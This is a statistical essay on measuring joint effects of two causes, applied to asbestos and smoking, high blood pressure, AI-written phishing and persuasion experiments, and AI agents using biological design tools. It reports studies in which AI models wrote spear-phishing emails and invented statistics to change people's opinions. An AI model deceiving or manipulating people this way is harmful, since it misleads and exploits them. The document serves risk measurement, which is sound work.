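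RERI = 40.9 − 8.6 − 6.1 + 1 ≈ 27

This looks enormous partly because the background risk is so small. VanderWeele and Knol give a hypothetical example in which the superadditivity contrast is 0.02 for both men and women, but RERI is 1 for the men and 2 for the women because the women's background risk is half the men's. The sign of RERI is informative, but its size means little without R00. The excess-risk test requires RERI to be greater than 1, because the test leaves out the R00 term, which equals 1 in these units.

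On the multiplicative scale, the two exposures together should raise the risk about 52.6 times. They raise it 40.9 times, which is 0.78 of the prediction. The same table can be far above additive and below multiplicative because the two predictions are so far apart. The gap between them is:

R00 × (RR10 − 1) × (RR01 − 1)

The additive prediction for the combined risk is 0.0151 and the multiplicative prediction is 0.0579, a gap of about 0.043. Any combined risk between the two is more than additive but less than multiplicative. If each exposure raised the background risk by only half, the gap would be less than 3 cases in 10,000.

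Asbestos multiplies a non-smoker's cancer risk by 6.1 and a smoker's by only 4.7, but it adds 355 cancers per 10,000 smokers and 56 per 10,000 non-smokers. VanderWeele and Knol would therefore remove asbestos from smokers' homes first. Published studies often omit the additive comparison that this decision requires. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, 61% of which assessed interaction or something close to it. Only one reported a measure on the additive scale. VanderWeele and Knol suspect that researchers use the multiplicative measure for convenience, because standard logistic regression software reports it automatically.

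### Studies that counted cancers

Real cases can show a similar pattern. According to the review *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a 1979 study of American insulation workers, with 276 lung cancer deaths, found risk ratios of about 10.9 for smoking, 5.2 for asbestos and 53 for both. These ratios give a RERI of about 38, and the combined ratio is about 0.94 times the product of the two separate ratios. *Synergy between asbestos and smoking on lung cancer risks* (1999) examined 12 studies and found that the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects in all of them.

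Later pooled estimates are much weaker. Ngamwong, Tangamornsuksan and colleagues (2015), in *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, combined 17 studies:

| Type of study | Asbestos only | Smoking only | Both | RERI, from the pooled ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 case-control studies (odds ratios) | 1.70 | 5.65 | 8.70 | 2.35 |
| 7 cohort studies (risk ratios) | 2.72 | 6.42 | 8.90 | 0.76 |

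Both RERIs are positive, but the cohort figure is below 1, so it fails the excess-risk test. The pooled cohorts are therefore evidence of joint action only if neither smoking nor asbestos ever prevents a lung cancer, which is easy to accept for two known carcinogens. The cohort evidence is also statistically weak. Ngamwong and colleagues measure synergy by dividing the joint excess risk by the sum of the separate excess risks. For the cohorts, the 95% interval of this ratio is 1.00 to 1.28, where 1.00 means no synergy.

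Part of the weakness may come from how the studies defined exposure. One study counted people who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day as non-smokers, which raises the risk in the comparison group and tends to shrink the ratios. Pooling also averages each ratio separately, so the three figures in each row don't describe any one population.

Some studies found no synergy. The systematic review *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* reports no interaction on either scale in a cohort of Quebec asbestos miners, but a more than additive effect in a British cohort. A later study of North American insulators, also described in *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, found that smoking had a roughly additive effect with asbestos exposure alone but a more than additive effect with asbestosis, the lung scarring that heavy exposure causes. "Asbestos"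 may be too broad a factor for one answer to cover every case.

### Starting from the cases

Most of the pooled studies used a case-control design. Investigators find patients who already have lung cancer (the cases), choose a comparison group without it (the controls), and ask both groups about past exposures. They do this instead of following thousands of healthy people because lung cancer takes decades to develop.

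This saves time but loses the absolute risks. Suppose each cell of the table above represents 10,000 men, an invented number. Investigators recruit every man with lung cancer and one in 50 of the others.

| Group | Cases | Controls | Cases per control | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11 | 200 | 0.055 | 1 |
| Smoking only | 95 | 198 | 0.48 | 8.7 |
| Asbestos only | 67 | 199 | 0.34 | 6.1 |
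| Both | 450 | 191 | 2.36 | 42.8 |

In the study's files, 70% of the men with both exposures have cancer. This figure is meaningless, because it would fall to 54% if the investigators recruited twice as many controls. Recruiting more controls also lowers the number of cases per control, but by the same proportion in every group. Dividing each group's figure by that of the men with neither exposure therefore cancels the sampling fraction and leaves the odds ratio. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.)

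When an outcome is rare, its odds are close to its risk, so odds ratios approximate risk ratios. RERI from this table is 42.8 − 8.7 − 6.1 + 1, or about 29, compared with 27 from the true risks. The error comes mostly from the combined group, where the outcome, at 4.5%, is not quite rare enough for the approximation.

The outcome has to be rare in all four cells. VanderWeele and Knol mention 10% as a common limit. A disease that is rare in the population can still be common among people with both exposures, who matter most to the test. Campbell, Gatto and Schwartz warn in *Distributional interaction* (2005) that odds ratios can mislead about interaction on the multiplicative scale even when the disease is rare.

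Investigators can avoid the assumption by choosing controls differently. If they sample one in 50 of all the men at the start, including those who will later develop cancer, they get 200 controls in every cell. The ratio for both exposures is then (450/200) / (11/200) = 40.9, which is exactly the risk ratio. Epidemiologists call this case-base or case-cohort sampling. Investigators can also use density sampling, where they pick controls each time a case occurs from people still free of the disease. The odds ratios then estimate ratios of rates. *Testing for Sufficient-Cause Interactions in Case-Control Studies of Non-Rare Diseases* concludes that, with ordinary controls and a common disease, neither the RERI test nor PRISM is valid unless investigators know what fractions of cases and controls they sampled, which they rarely do.

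Investigators turn RERI back into an absolute risk by multiplying it by the background risk, as *Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis* explains. They can't get the background risk from a case-control study, so they need another source, such as a cancer registry.

### Estimating RERI and its uncertainty

In practice, investigators usually fit a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds:

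log odds = γ0 + γ1A + γ2B + γ3AB + terms for age and other confounders

A and B are 1 if the exposure is present and 0 if it is absent. The odds ratios follow from the fitted coefficients, and RERI from the odds ratios:

RERI = exp(γ1 + γ2 + γ3) − exp(γ1) − exp(γ2) + 1

Software reports γ3, the coefficient of the product term, as "the interaction". It measures interaction on the multiplicative scale and can be zero or negative even when RERI is well above zero, as in the smoking and asbestos table.

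Adjusting for confounders can change the result considerably. *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes in a Pooled Analysis* (Olsson, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2017) pooled 14 case-control studies with 16,901 lung cancer cases and 20,965 controls. The odds ratio for men who had ever worked with asbestos was 1.43 when adjusted only for age and study. It fell to 1.29 after adjustment for smoking, and to 1.24 after further adjustment for work in other jobs with a known lung cancer risk.

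RERI also needs a confidence interval, which is usually calculated with the delta method. This method estimates how much RERI would change if each coefficient were slightly off, and it produces an interval that is symmetric around the estimate. Because RERI's sampling distribution is lopsided, many analysts prefer the bootstrap. They draw new samples at random from their own data, recalculate RERI for each one, and use the range of the middle 95% of results as the interval.

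Neither method helps much if the study is small. *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,000 case-control studies, each with 300 cases, 300 controls and a true RERI of 12. The estimates ranged from −2.83 to 32.91. Their median was close to the true value, but a reader usually has only one study. In these simulations only a tenth of the people had both exposures, and the combined odds ratio was 20, a larger effect than most studies can expect to find.

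Olsson and colleagues used a much larger data set and bootstrapped intervals, and found that the combined effect of smoking and asbestos was more than additive in men for all three main types of lung cancer. In women, the intervals included zero for all but one type. This may reflect a lack of information, because only 11% of the female controls had ever worked with asbestos, compared with 41% of the male controls, and the women's exposure was typically lower.

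### A common outcome: high blood pressure

Lee tries PRISM on a cohort study of high blood pressure, which is far more common than lung cancer. Factor A is being 40 or older, and factor B is having a body mass index (BMI) of 25 or more.

| Group | People | With high blood pressure | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,810 | 79 | 4.4% |
| Older only | 681 | 100 | 14.7% |
| High BMI only | 1,385 | 153 | 11.0% |
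| Both | 1,021 | 278 | 27.2% |

PRISM compares the chances of escaping the outcome:

PRISM = (0.853 × 0.890) / (0.728 × 0.956) ≈ 1.09

Its 95% interval is 1.03 to 1.15, so Lee finds synergy. The excess-risk test gives 0.272 − 0.147 − 0.110 = 0.015, with a standard error of about 0.021. Lee reports a p-value of 0.24, so if the true excess were zero, chance would produce an excess at least this large about a quarter of the time.

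The ordinary superadditivity contrast also shows synergy, at 0.059 with a 95% interval of about 0.016 to 0.101, so the use of perils explains less of the disagreement than it seems to. The excess-risk test fails because of the background risk, which is 4.4 percentage points here, compared with only 0.11 in the lung cancer table.

| Combined risk | Lung cancer | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
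| Noisy-OR prediction | 1.51% | 20.6% |
| Superadditivity threshold | 1.51% | 21.4% |
| Excess-risk threshold | 1.62% | 25.7% |
| Figure in the data | 4.50% | 27.2% |
| Multiplicative prediction | 5.79% | 37.2% |

PRISM and the excess-risk test also test different hypotheses. Under Lee's assumptions, a PRISM above 1 shows that some sufficient cause needs both factors present or that some sufficient cause needs both absent. To single out a joint effect of older age and high BMI without assuming monotonicity, Lee drops the background term from PRISM, which raises the p-value to 0.0575, the fair figure to compare with 0.24. On these data, much of the evidence for joint action depends on assuming that neither older age nor high BMI ever prevents high blood pressure.

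Odds ratios would be badly misleading here. RERI is 1.3 when calculated from the risks and 2.7 when calculated from the odds. Running the excess-risk test on odds instead of risks would lower the p-value from 0.24 to about 0.01. Only 4.4% of the people with neither factor have high blood pressure, so checking rarity in that group alone would not reveal the problem. *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios* finds that the error from using odds ratios grows with the baseline incidence of the outcome, and recommends formulas designed for odds.

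Lee warns against taking the result as evidence of real synergy, because the study split both age and BMI into two levels, which can create an excess by itself, as with the weak and strong voice programs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 4% for a young person with a BMI of 22, that being older adds 8 percentage points, and that each extra unit of BMI adds 1 point at any age. If people in the high-BMI group average 27 when young and 31 when older, the four risks are 4%, 12%, 9% and 21%, and the superadditivity contrast is 4 points. The contrast in Lee's data is 5.9 points, so a BMI difference of this kind between the age groups could account for much of it. Analysing age and BMI as continuous measurements would help to show whether the excess comes from real synergy or from the two-level split.

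### Exposure, outcome and population

Olsson and colleagues could run their tests because their measure of exposure didn't depend on anyone remembering asbestos. They used 27,958 personal measurements of airborne fibres, taken between 1971 and 2009, to estimate the exposure in each job, region and year, and linked these estimates to people's work histories. Cases and controls have little reason to report their job titles differently. The method is still crude, since everyone with the same job code in the same region and year gets the same exposure. It also depends on which jobs count as exposed. Counting only those that experts rated as high-exposure cuts the share of exposed male controls from 41% to 6%.

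The outcome was easier to establish. Pathologists can identify lung cancer from tissue or cells without knowing where the patient worked. In Lee's example, investigators had a blood pressure result for all 4,897 people, including those who felt well.

Choosing controls from a defined population took more care. In Olsson and colleagues' studies, an average of 83% of the cases approached took part, but only 70% of the controls did, and manual workers were less likely to take part as controls. This would leave too few asbestos workers in the comparison group and exaggerate the effect of asbestos. Still, the investigators knew whom they had approached, so they could estimate the bias. Ngamwong and colleagues had to exclude a 1986 study by Hilt and colleagues because the numbers of controls were missing. A list of lung cancer patients who smoked and worked with asbestos can't show how many people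 with the same exposures stayed healthy.

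## Phishing and persuasion experiments

An experimenter who sends out test emails knows who received each one, including the people who ignored it, so the study includes its own comparison group. Random assignment also spreads gullible people across the cells. Experiments on people therefore suit both tests on AI, but few researchers have filled all four cells. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly tailored an AI model's messages to the reader, and tailoring is the obvious second factor to cross with AI writing. The experiments below measured clicks on harmless links or changes of opinion, not money lost.

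### Four kinds of phishing email

In an early experiment, described in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues recruited 112 people around a university, told them to expect marketing emails and randomly divided them into four groups of about 28. The control group received an existing phishing email. The second group received one written by GPT-4, and the third received one the researchers wrote by hand using a set of expert rules called the V-Triad. For the fourth group, the researchers used the rules to guide and improve GPT-4's email. Factor A is GPT-4 and factor B is the expert rules. The rules aren't an AI capability, but the tests work for any two causes.

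The paper gives each click rate as a range: 19–28% for the control email, 30–44% for GPT-4, 69–79% for the expert rules and 43–81% for both. These ranges are not margins of error. Only 77 of the 112 people answered the follow-up emails, and Heiding and colleagues suspected that some of the others rarely checked their inboxes, so they calculated each rate twice. The lower figure counts everyone. The higher one counts only "active" people, who either clicked or explained afterwards why they hadn't. (The ranges imply about 78 active people in all, which fits.)

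| Click rate | Everyone | Active people only |
|---|---|---|
| Control email (R00) | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 only (R10) | 30% | 44% |
| Expert rules only (R01) | 69% | 79% |
| Both (R11) | 43% | 81% |
| Noisy-OR prediction for both | 73% | 84% |
| Superadditivity threshold | 80% | 95% |
| Excess-risk threshold | 99% | 123% |

When people are counted the same way in all four groups, the superadditivity contrast is −0.37 for everyone and −0.14 for active people, so neither count gives evidence of compounding. The groups are small and the 95% margins are about ±0.34 and ±0.40, respectively, so a small positive contrast is still possible among active people. Treating the figures as plain ranges allows a contrast anywhere from −0.61 to +0.10, but a positive value requires counting only active people in the combined group and everyone in the two single-factor groups.

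Counting everyone is safer than leaving out the inactive people. Anyone who clicked was automatically active, so the exclusion removes only people who didn't click, about 13% of the expert-rules group and 47% of the combined group. With such uneven losses, the groups may no longer be comparable, even though assignment was random. But 43% understates how well the email worked if the inactive people in the combined group never saw it, and 81% overstates it if they saw it and ignored it. The data don't show which happened, and both tests depend more on R11 than on any other figure.

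Everyone in a group received essentially the same email, so each cell's rate measures how well one email did. Another email produced by the same method might have done much better or worse, and adding recipients would not have reduced that uncertainty.

### No room above 100%

Among active people, the combined click rate would have to exceed 123% to pass the excess-risk test. No result can pass it once R10 + R01 reaches 1. If we count everyone, the threshold is 99%, so all 28 or so people in the combined group would have had to click. We therefore can't tell from a failure at these rates whether the two factors act jointly.

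The 100% ceiling limits the superadditivity test slightly less because the test adds back the background rate, and the noisy-OR prediction always stays below 100%. The combined emails also fell short of both thresholds, by a wide margin among everyone and a small one among active people.

The high click rates were partly due to the experiment's set-up. Participants had agreed to receive emails of roughly this kind, and anyone who didn't click got the same email again three days later. Heiding and colleagues think the real click rate for ordinary phishing is probably lower than their control group's. Counting only clicks on the first email, or a later step that fewer people reach, would lower all four rates and leave more room below 100% for the tests to detect compounding.

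### AI with human help

A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, ran a similar experiment on 101 people, again in four groups. The click rate was 12% for the control email, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with human help. The AI was mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, so the design matters more here than the rates.

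If these figures were put straight into the four cells, with AI as factor A and human expertise as factor B, the superadditivity contrast would be 0.56 − 0.54 − 0.54 + 0.12 = −0.40, and the excess-risk threshold would be 108%. The AI and the experts would then look almost completely redundant.

But "AI with human help" isn't a true both-factors cell, partly because the AI-only cell already contained the expertise. The researchers had written the V-Triad and other established persuasion principles into the AI's instructions, which would have counted as the combined condition in the 2023 experiment.

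The human help was also slight. People reviewed every email in the last group but changed the text of only 48%, and three quarters of those changes were minor, such as replacing a word or two. Perhaps one email in eight, then, had a substantial change to its text. Reviewers also corrected the AI's background research in 8% of cases. For a separate analysis, Heiding and colleagues merged the two AI groups because the emails were so similar. The difference between 54% and 56% is about what we would expect if both groups had received the same kind of email.

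The expert emails were also less personalised than the AI emails. The experts wrote one message for a whole group of students and researchers, while the AI system looked up each person and wrote to them individually. The comparison therefore varies the degree of personalisation as well as the writer. That doesn't matter much for the study's question of whether automated phishing had caught up with experts, but it leaves out at least two of the four cells needed to test for joint action.

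A practical ceiling may also have kept the results close together. Only 60 of the 101 participants clicked or claimed their reward. If the other 41 never opened the email, no email could have done much better than 59%, and three quite different methods all came close to that limit. Near such a ceiling, the cells would have similar results whether or not the methods would add to each other on a harder task.

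### Arms that change a third thing

*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) comes closer to crossing two capabilities of the same model. In the study, 33 people debated GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on topics where few people hold fixed views. In the simple version, the model just tried to persuade. In the personalised version, it also had the person's demographic details and the results of a short personality test. In the statistics version, it supported its case with figures, which it could invent. The mixed version combined personalisation and figures. Everyone took part in all four kinds of debate and also read two ready-made arguments, for a total of 198 trials.

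The outcome is whether the person's opinion moved towards the model's side on a seven-point scale:

| Chance that opinion moved as intended | No invented statistics | Invented statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No personal data | R00 = 42.7% | R01 = 43.5% |
| Personal data | R10 = 34.0% | R11 = 51.0% |

The superadditivity contrast is 0.510 − 0.340 − 0.435 + 0.427 = +0.162, the first positive result in this group of experiments. The excess-risk result is −0.265. Each percentage has a margin of about ±17 points. If we treat the four estimates as independent, the margin on the contrast is roughly ±34 points, so the result is consistent with a true value of zero. The estimates are not quite independent, since the same people produced all of them.

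A larger study with the same design would not settle the question, because the mixed version changed the system as well as the strategy. The other versions each used a single model with a single set of instructions. The mixed version used three. One suggested how to approach the person, another proposed statistics, and the third read their discussion and wrote the reply. If this arrangement alone raised the chance of persuasion by 16 points, it would account for the whole contrast.

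Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their design conflated some factors, and they give the third, the three-model arrangement, an important role in explaining the result. They suggest that the private discussion allowed the system to concentrate on one or two personal traits, whereas the personalised version tried to use everything it knew about the person. If they're right, the interaction is at least partly between personal data and the three-model arrangement. To test this, they would have to run the arrangement without personal data or invented statistics, and then with each one alone.

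A recent phishing survey has a similar problem. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people how they would respond to AI-written emails with increasing amounts of detail about their workplace. The most personalised emails were the most convincing, but they were also the only ones that mentioned a coworker. The paper calls for a balanced experiment to separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of mentioning a coworker.

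Other studies cross their factors properly but don't supply the four risks. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) combined the same scam-call scripts with human and synthetic voices in different vocal styles, played 16 clips to 22 people, and asked them whether each voice was human. Their answers don't measure whether the scam would work, because a listener who can't tell may still refuse to pay. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), AI models and paid humans tried to steer people towards right or wrong quiz answers. The second factor is the direction of the persuasion, which is present in every cell, so no cell can serve as R00.

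### Debates with and without personal data

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with four clear cells. The researchers randomly assigned 900 people to short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Each cell had 150 debates. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers recoded the ratings so that higher always meant closer to the opponent's side.

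Factor A is GPT-4 instead of a human, and factor B is personal data. The results are odds ratios for ending the debate closer to the opponent's side:

| Opponent | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human, no personal data | 1 | (reference) |
| GPT-4, no personal data | 1.219 | 0.838 to 1.773 |
| Human, personal data | 0.843 | 0.578 to 1.230 |
| GPT-4, personal data | 1.812 | 1.260 to 2.607 |

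Using odds ratios, the superadditivity contrast is 1.812 − 1.219 − 0.843 + 1 = 0.750 and the excess-risk contrast is −0.250. The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), had 820 participants and odds ratios of 1.817, 1.213 and 0.826, which give contrasts of 0.778 and −0.222. In both cases the superadditivity contrast is positive and the excess-risk contrast is negative, so the case for joint action depends on assuming monotonicity.

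A rough calculation from the published intervals gives the superadditivity contrast a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 1.46, which only just excludes zero. The 95% interval for the excess-risk contrast is about −0.96 to 0.46.

The contrast compares the effect of personal data on GPT-4 with its effect on humans. With the data, the odds ratio rose by 0.593 for GPT-4 and fell by 0.157 for humans, which together make up the 0.750. About a fifth of the apparent compounding therefore comes from humans doing worse with the data. They may have had too little time to use it. The preprint notes that human debaters had to take in their opponent's details without any extra time, which is no obstacle for GPT-4.

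*Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) withdrew the claim that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without. The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds with personal data, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. GPT-4 with personal data is still clearly more persuasive than a human without it, but this compares having both capabilities (R11) with having neither (R00). It shows that the combination works, but not whether the personal data contributed.

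#### What the odds conceal

These contrasts all use odds ratios, which are close to risk ratios only when the outcome is rare, and ending a debate at 3 or above on a five-point scale is not rare.

The table illustrates how much this matters. Its first column gives invented shares of people with the same starting opinion who would end above a given point on the scale after debating a human who had no personal data about them. The other columns are calculated from the published odds ratios.

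| R00 (invented) | R10 | R01 | R11 | Superadditivity contrast | Excess-risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23.4% | 17.4% | 31.2% | +0.10 | 41% |
| 50% | 54.9% | 45.7% | 64.4% | +0.14 | 101% |
| 80% | 83.0% | 77.1% | 87.9% | +0.08 | 160% |

The superadditivity contrast is positive in every row, but its size relative to R00 falls from about 0.52 to 0.10. Calculated with odds, it is 0.75. The excess-risk test is again limited because a risk cannot exceed 1. If half or more of the people would end above the chosen point anyway, no result could pass. Odds have no upper limit, so on that scale the same failure looks like a near miss, only 0.25 short of passing.

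With other figures, the contrasts can be positive in odds but negative in risks. Suppose, in another invented example, that R00 is 50% and the odds ratios are 3, 3 and 7. In odds, the superadditivity contrast is +2 and the excess-risk contrast is +1, so both tests appear to indicate joint action. The corresponding risks are 50%, 75%, 75% and 87.5%, which give a superadditivity contrast of −0.125 and an excess-risk contrast of −0.625.

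The scale has five ordered answers, so a researcher can cut it in four places, and each cut gives a different set of risks. The statistical model that Salvi and colleagues used assumes that the debate conditions have the same odds ratios at every cut. That is a reasonable way to summarise the data in one number, but the contrast in risks will generally still differ from cut to cut. It would be better to report the shares above each cut in all four cells and apply the tests to each set. The share of people who moved towards their opponent would be an even better measure, because someone who agreed with the opponent from the start can end high on the scale without having changed their mind.

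### When a factor works backwards

Monotonicity requires that neither factor ever prevents the outcome in anyone, and three results from these experiments give reason to doubt that it holds. Humans were less persuasive with personal data than without it. GPT-4o-mini was too in *Tailored Truths*, where its success rate fell from 42.7% to 34.0% with personal data. Among all participants in the 2023 phishing study, the click rate was 69% for the expert rules alone and 43% when GPT-4 was added. These results are not conclusive, because the first two differences are well within the margin of error and the third depends on the uneven losses.

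Charity appeals provide stronger evidence. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) ran two experiments, with 658 and 642 people, that varied the writer (human or GPT-4.5) and whether the post was generic, tailored to the reader, or tailored to somebody with a different age, sex, politics and religious outlook. Each person read one post of each combination and could share a ten-cent bonus among the charities. GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more money than the humans'. Correct tailoring increased donations in the second experiment, and false tailoring reduced them in the first. The posts competed for the same bonus, so the donations don't translate directly into four separate risks, but they do show that personalisation can backfire when the profile is wrong.

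The automated research in the 2024 phishing study profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases, and *Engineered Persuasion* found that incorrect or vague details made readers suspicious. A generic message might have worked on some of these people where a tailored one failed.

Monotonicity is even harder to defend when the alternative to AI is a human. In the invoice fraud, a thief without the letter program had no fluent letter, but in the debates, a participant without GPT-4 faced a person, who might be persuasive in a different way. Monotonicity would mean that GPT-4 persuades everyone whom that person would have persuaded. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 relied more on logic and facts, while humans told more stories and expressed more support and trust. At least some people probably respond better to the human approach.

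For that reason, I read the positive contrast from the debates as a sign that GPT-4 used personal data better than humans did. It is weak evidence that anyone needed both GPT-4 and personal data to change their mind.

### A four-cell experiment with thousands of people

The largest experiments of this kind avoid several of these problems. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to AI models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

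One of the three studies crossed two methods of making a model more persuasive. The first, fine-tuning, trained the model on conversations that had already changed people's minds. The second, reply selection, had another model choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Both are additions to the same model, so "absent" really means absent. The researchers tried all four combinations on a small and a large version of Llama 3.1, a model with freely available weights:

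| Average change in agreement, in points | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 5.93 | 7.64 |
| Fine-tuning only | 6.72 | 7.81 |
| Reply selection only | 8.97 | 9.76 |
| Both | 9.07 | 9.93 |
| Superadditivity contrast | −0.69 | 0.00 |

For the two models together, the estimated contrast is −0.26 points, with an interval from −1.11 to 0.60. Reply selection helped a good deal, fine-tuning hardly helped, and there is no sign that they compounded. With more than 19,000 conversations in the analysis, an excess of one point or more looks unlikely.

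The contrast test still applies to these results, although they are averages rather than risks. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100, the average equals the sum of the shares of people who score above 0, above 1, and so on up to 99. If the contrast in averages is positive, the contrast in shares must therefore be positive for at least one cut-off. Under monotonicity, some people then score above that cut-off only when both factors are present. The excess-risk test is useless on these averages because typical ratings after a conversation were close to 70, and the combined average would have to exceed about 140 on a scale that stops at 100.

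The same project also tested two factors that may well compound: the model version and an instruction to use facts. In another of the studies, the researchers gave each model one of eight sets of instructions at random. The most effective was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. With an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, this instruction moved opinion by 10.37 points, compared with 8.52 for the other instructions. With a March 2025 version, the figures were 15.37 and 11.84. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the instruction's advantage was 1.71 points larger with the newer version, with an interval from −0.04 to 3.47.

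The result is larger for GPT-4.5, which moved opinion by 10.49 points with the other instructions and 15.51 with the request for facts. If the separate effects simply added, the second figure would be 12.34, so the contrast is about 3.2 points. The reported standard errors imply a margin of about 2 points at most, so the interval excludes zero. An earlier study in the project, in which fewer people used these models, gives about 2.0 points for the same comparison, but with a margin of up to 3.6.

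The number of factual claims may explain this, because more claims generally went with more persuasion. Asking for facts raised the older GPT-4o's claims per conversation from about 3 to 11, and the newer one's from about 9 to 28. Only 62% of the newer model's claims were then accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Falsehood by itself doesn't seem to have helped. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the large Llama model to make information up, it became no more persuasive.

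Even here, "newer model" covers several changes. The two versions of GPT-4o differ in training that OpenAI hasn't described, and GPT-4.5 is probably larger as well. The comparison instructions also vary, and some worked worse than simply asking the model to be persuasive. Assuming monotonicity is no safer than before, since a reader who enjoys a story may be bored by 28 facts. But the contrast does show a practical risk of testing one change at a time. Someone who had tested GPT-4.5 with ordinary instructions, and the request for facts on only the older GPT-4o, would have expected about 12 points of persuasion from combining them but got more than 15.

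## AI agents combined with biological design tools

The best-known claim that two AI capabilities compound is in Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which distinguishes language models from biological design tools. Language models such as GPT-4 explain science in ordinary words and help with research, so they lower the skill that misuse requires. Biological design tools learn from biological data and propose new proteins and similar designs. Sandbrink expects these tools to help mainly sophisticated groups, by raising the limit of what anyone can do. He argues that the two together could raise that limit and bring it within reach of many more people.

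He supports this with the history of weapons programmes and a schematic drawing without numbers. Invented numbers can illustrate the claim. Let factor A be help from a language model, factor B be help from a design tool, and the outcome be the number of people who could reach a given level of capability.

| Share who reach the level (invented figures) | R00 | R10 | R01 | R11 | Superadditivity contrast |
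|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bar: already possible without either | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 0 |
| High bar: impossible without the tool | 0% | 0% | 1% | 10% | +9 points |

At the low bar, only the language model makes a difference. At the high bar, a few experts succeed with the design tool alone, and the language model lets other people use it. The two act jointly only in the second row, which also passes the excess-risk test. An experiment on routine tasks could therefore find no compounding without contradicting Sandbrink.

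The claim's current version appears in the Frontier Model Forum brief of July 2026, which repeats both effects and warns of risks "that neither technology presents to the same degree in isolation". This warning is weaker than it sounds because, read literally, it only requires R11 to be larger than both R10 and R01. That is Ramsahai's condition, and it holds for almost any two useful tools. The brief is mostly about AI agents, which are language models that can plan a task, run software and keep working without supervision. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, agents can now operate specialised tools for people who just describe what they want. The Forum notes that such an agent can lower the barrier without advancing biology.

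### Tests of agents with tools

In the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven large language model (LLM) agents on the early stages of this work. They first asked the agents 61 questions about which tool suits which job, each in multiple-choice and open form. Six of the seven agents correctly answered more than 80% of the multiple-choice questions that simply described a function. Scores were lower on questions set within a larger project, partly because commercial models refused to answer some of them, but accuracy was also lower on the questions that the agents did answer. The two sets contained different questions, so the added context may not be what made the second set harder.

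In the second part, the agents had to run two tools by themselves. Many of the agents that didn't refuse could do this, though not reliably, and extra biological background in the instructions didn't consistently help. The whole study took place on computers, and Lee and colleagues did not check whether any of the designs would work.

These results don't fill the four cells, because every agent that ran a tool had been given one, and there were no human participants. Adding the missing groups wouldn't be enough, because the outcome was operating the tool. Nobody can do that without having it, so R00 and R10 would be zero by definition. Both contrasts would then reduce to R11 − R01, the agent's uplift for someone who already has the tool. The project-based questions from Lee and colleagues measure how accurate the agents are. Lee and colleagues describe them as measuring the marginal uplift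 an agent may give in choosing tools, but that would require a comparison with unaided people.

Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, come a little closer to testing the combination. They criticize risk assessments for mostly testing language models or biological models "in isolation", and their benchmark has agents use design tools in a protein-design workflow. Seven of the 15 models refused every task. Eleven human specialists did three of the tasks without AI assistants. On the task that required running a design tool, they averaged 0.86 out of 1, the same as the best general-purpose model. On planning, they averaged 0.55, while the two models that did best overall scored 0.88.

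Comparing the specialists with the agents is not equivalent to comparing the tool-only cell with the cell that has both the tools and an agent. The specialists are far more skilled than the people Sandbrink worries about, and the agents worked without a person. The comparison therefore mixes the agent's contribution with a difference in expertise, and it has no group working without the tools.

The benchmark in *Same Biology, Different Scores* (2026) includes two matched pairs of tasks, each testing the same scientific content with and without the need to write code, so that researchers can tell missing knowledge from trouble with software. A better study could use a similar pair, giving an agent a design tool in one version and withholding it in the other. This would take little effort and would supply R10 and R11 for agents working alone. The other two cells would still need people, or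 at least an agreed stand-in for a person without an agent.

### Uplift trials with one factor

The trials that do include people compare language models plus the internet with the internet alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems to solve on a computer ("in silico"). Ten alternated between working with and without AI, and the other 47 worked in only one condition, typically on a single long task. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the participants probably weren't getting the most out of them.

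Participants in the AI condition could consult several models and check one against another. If some of those models compounded each other's effects, the 4.16 figure includes the extra effect, which can't be separated out with this study design.

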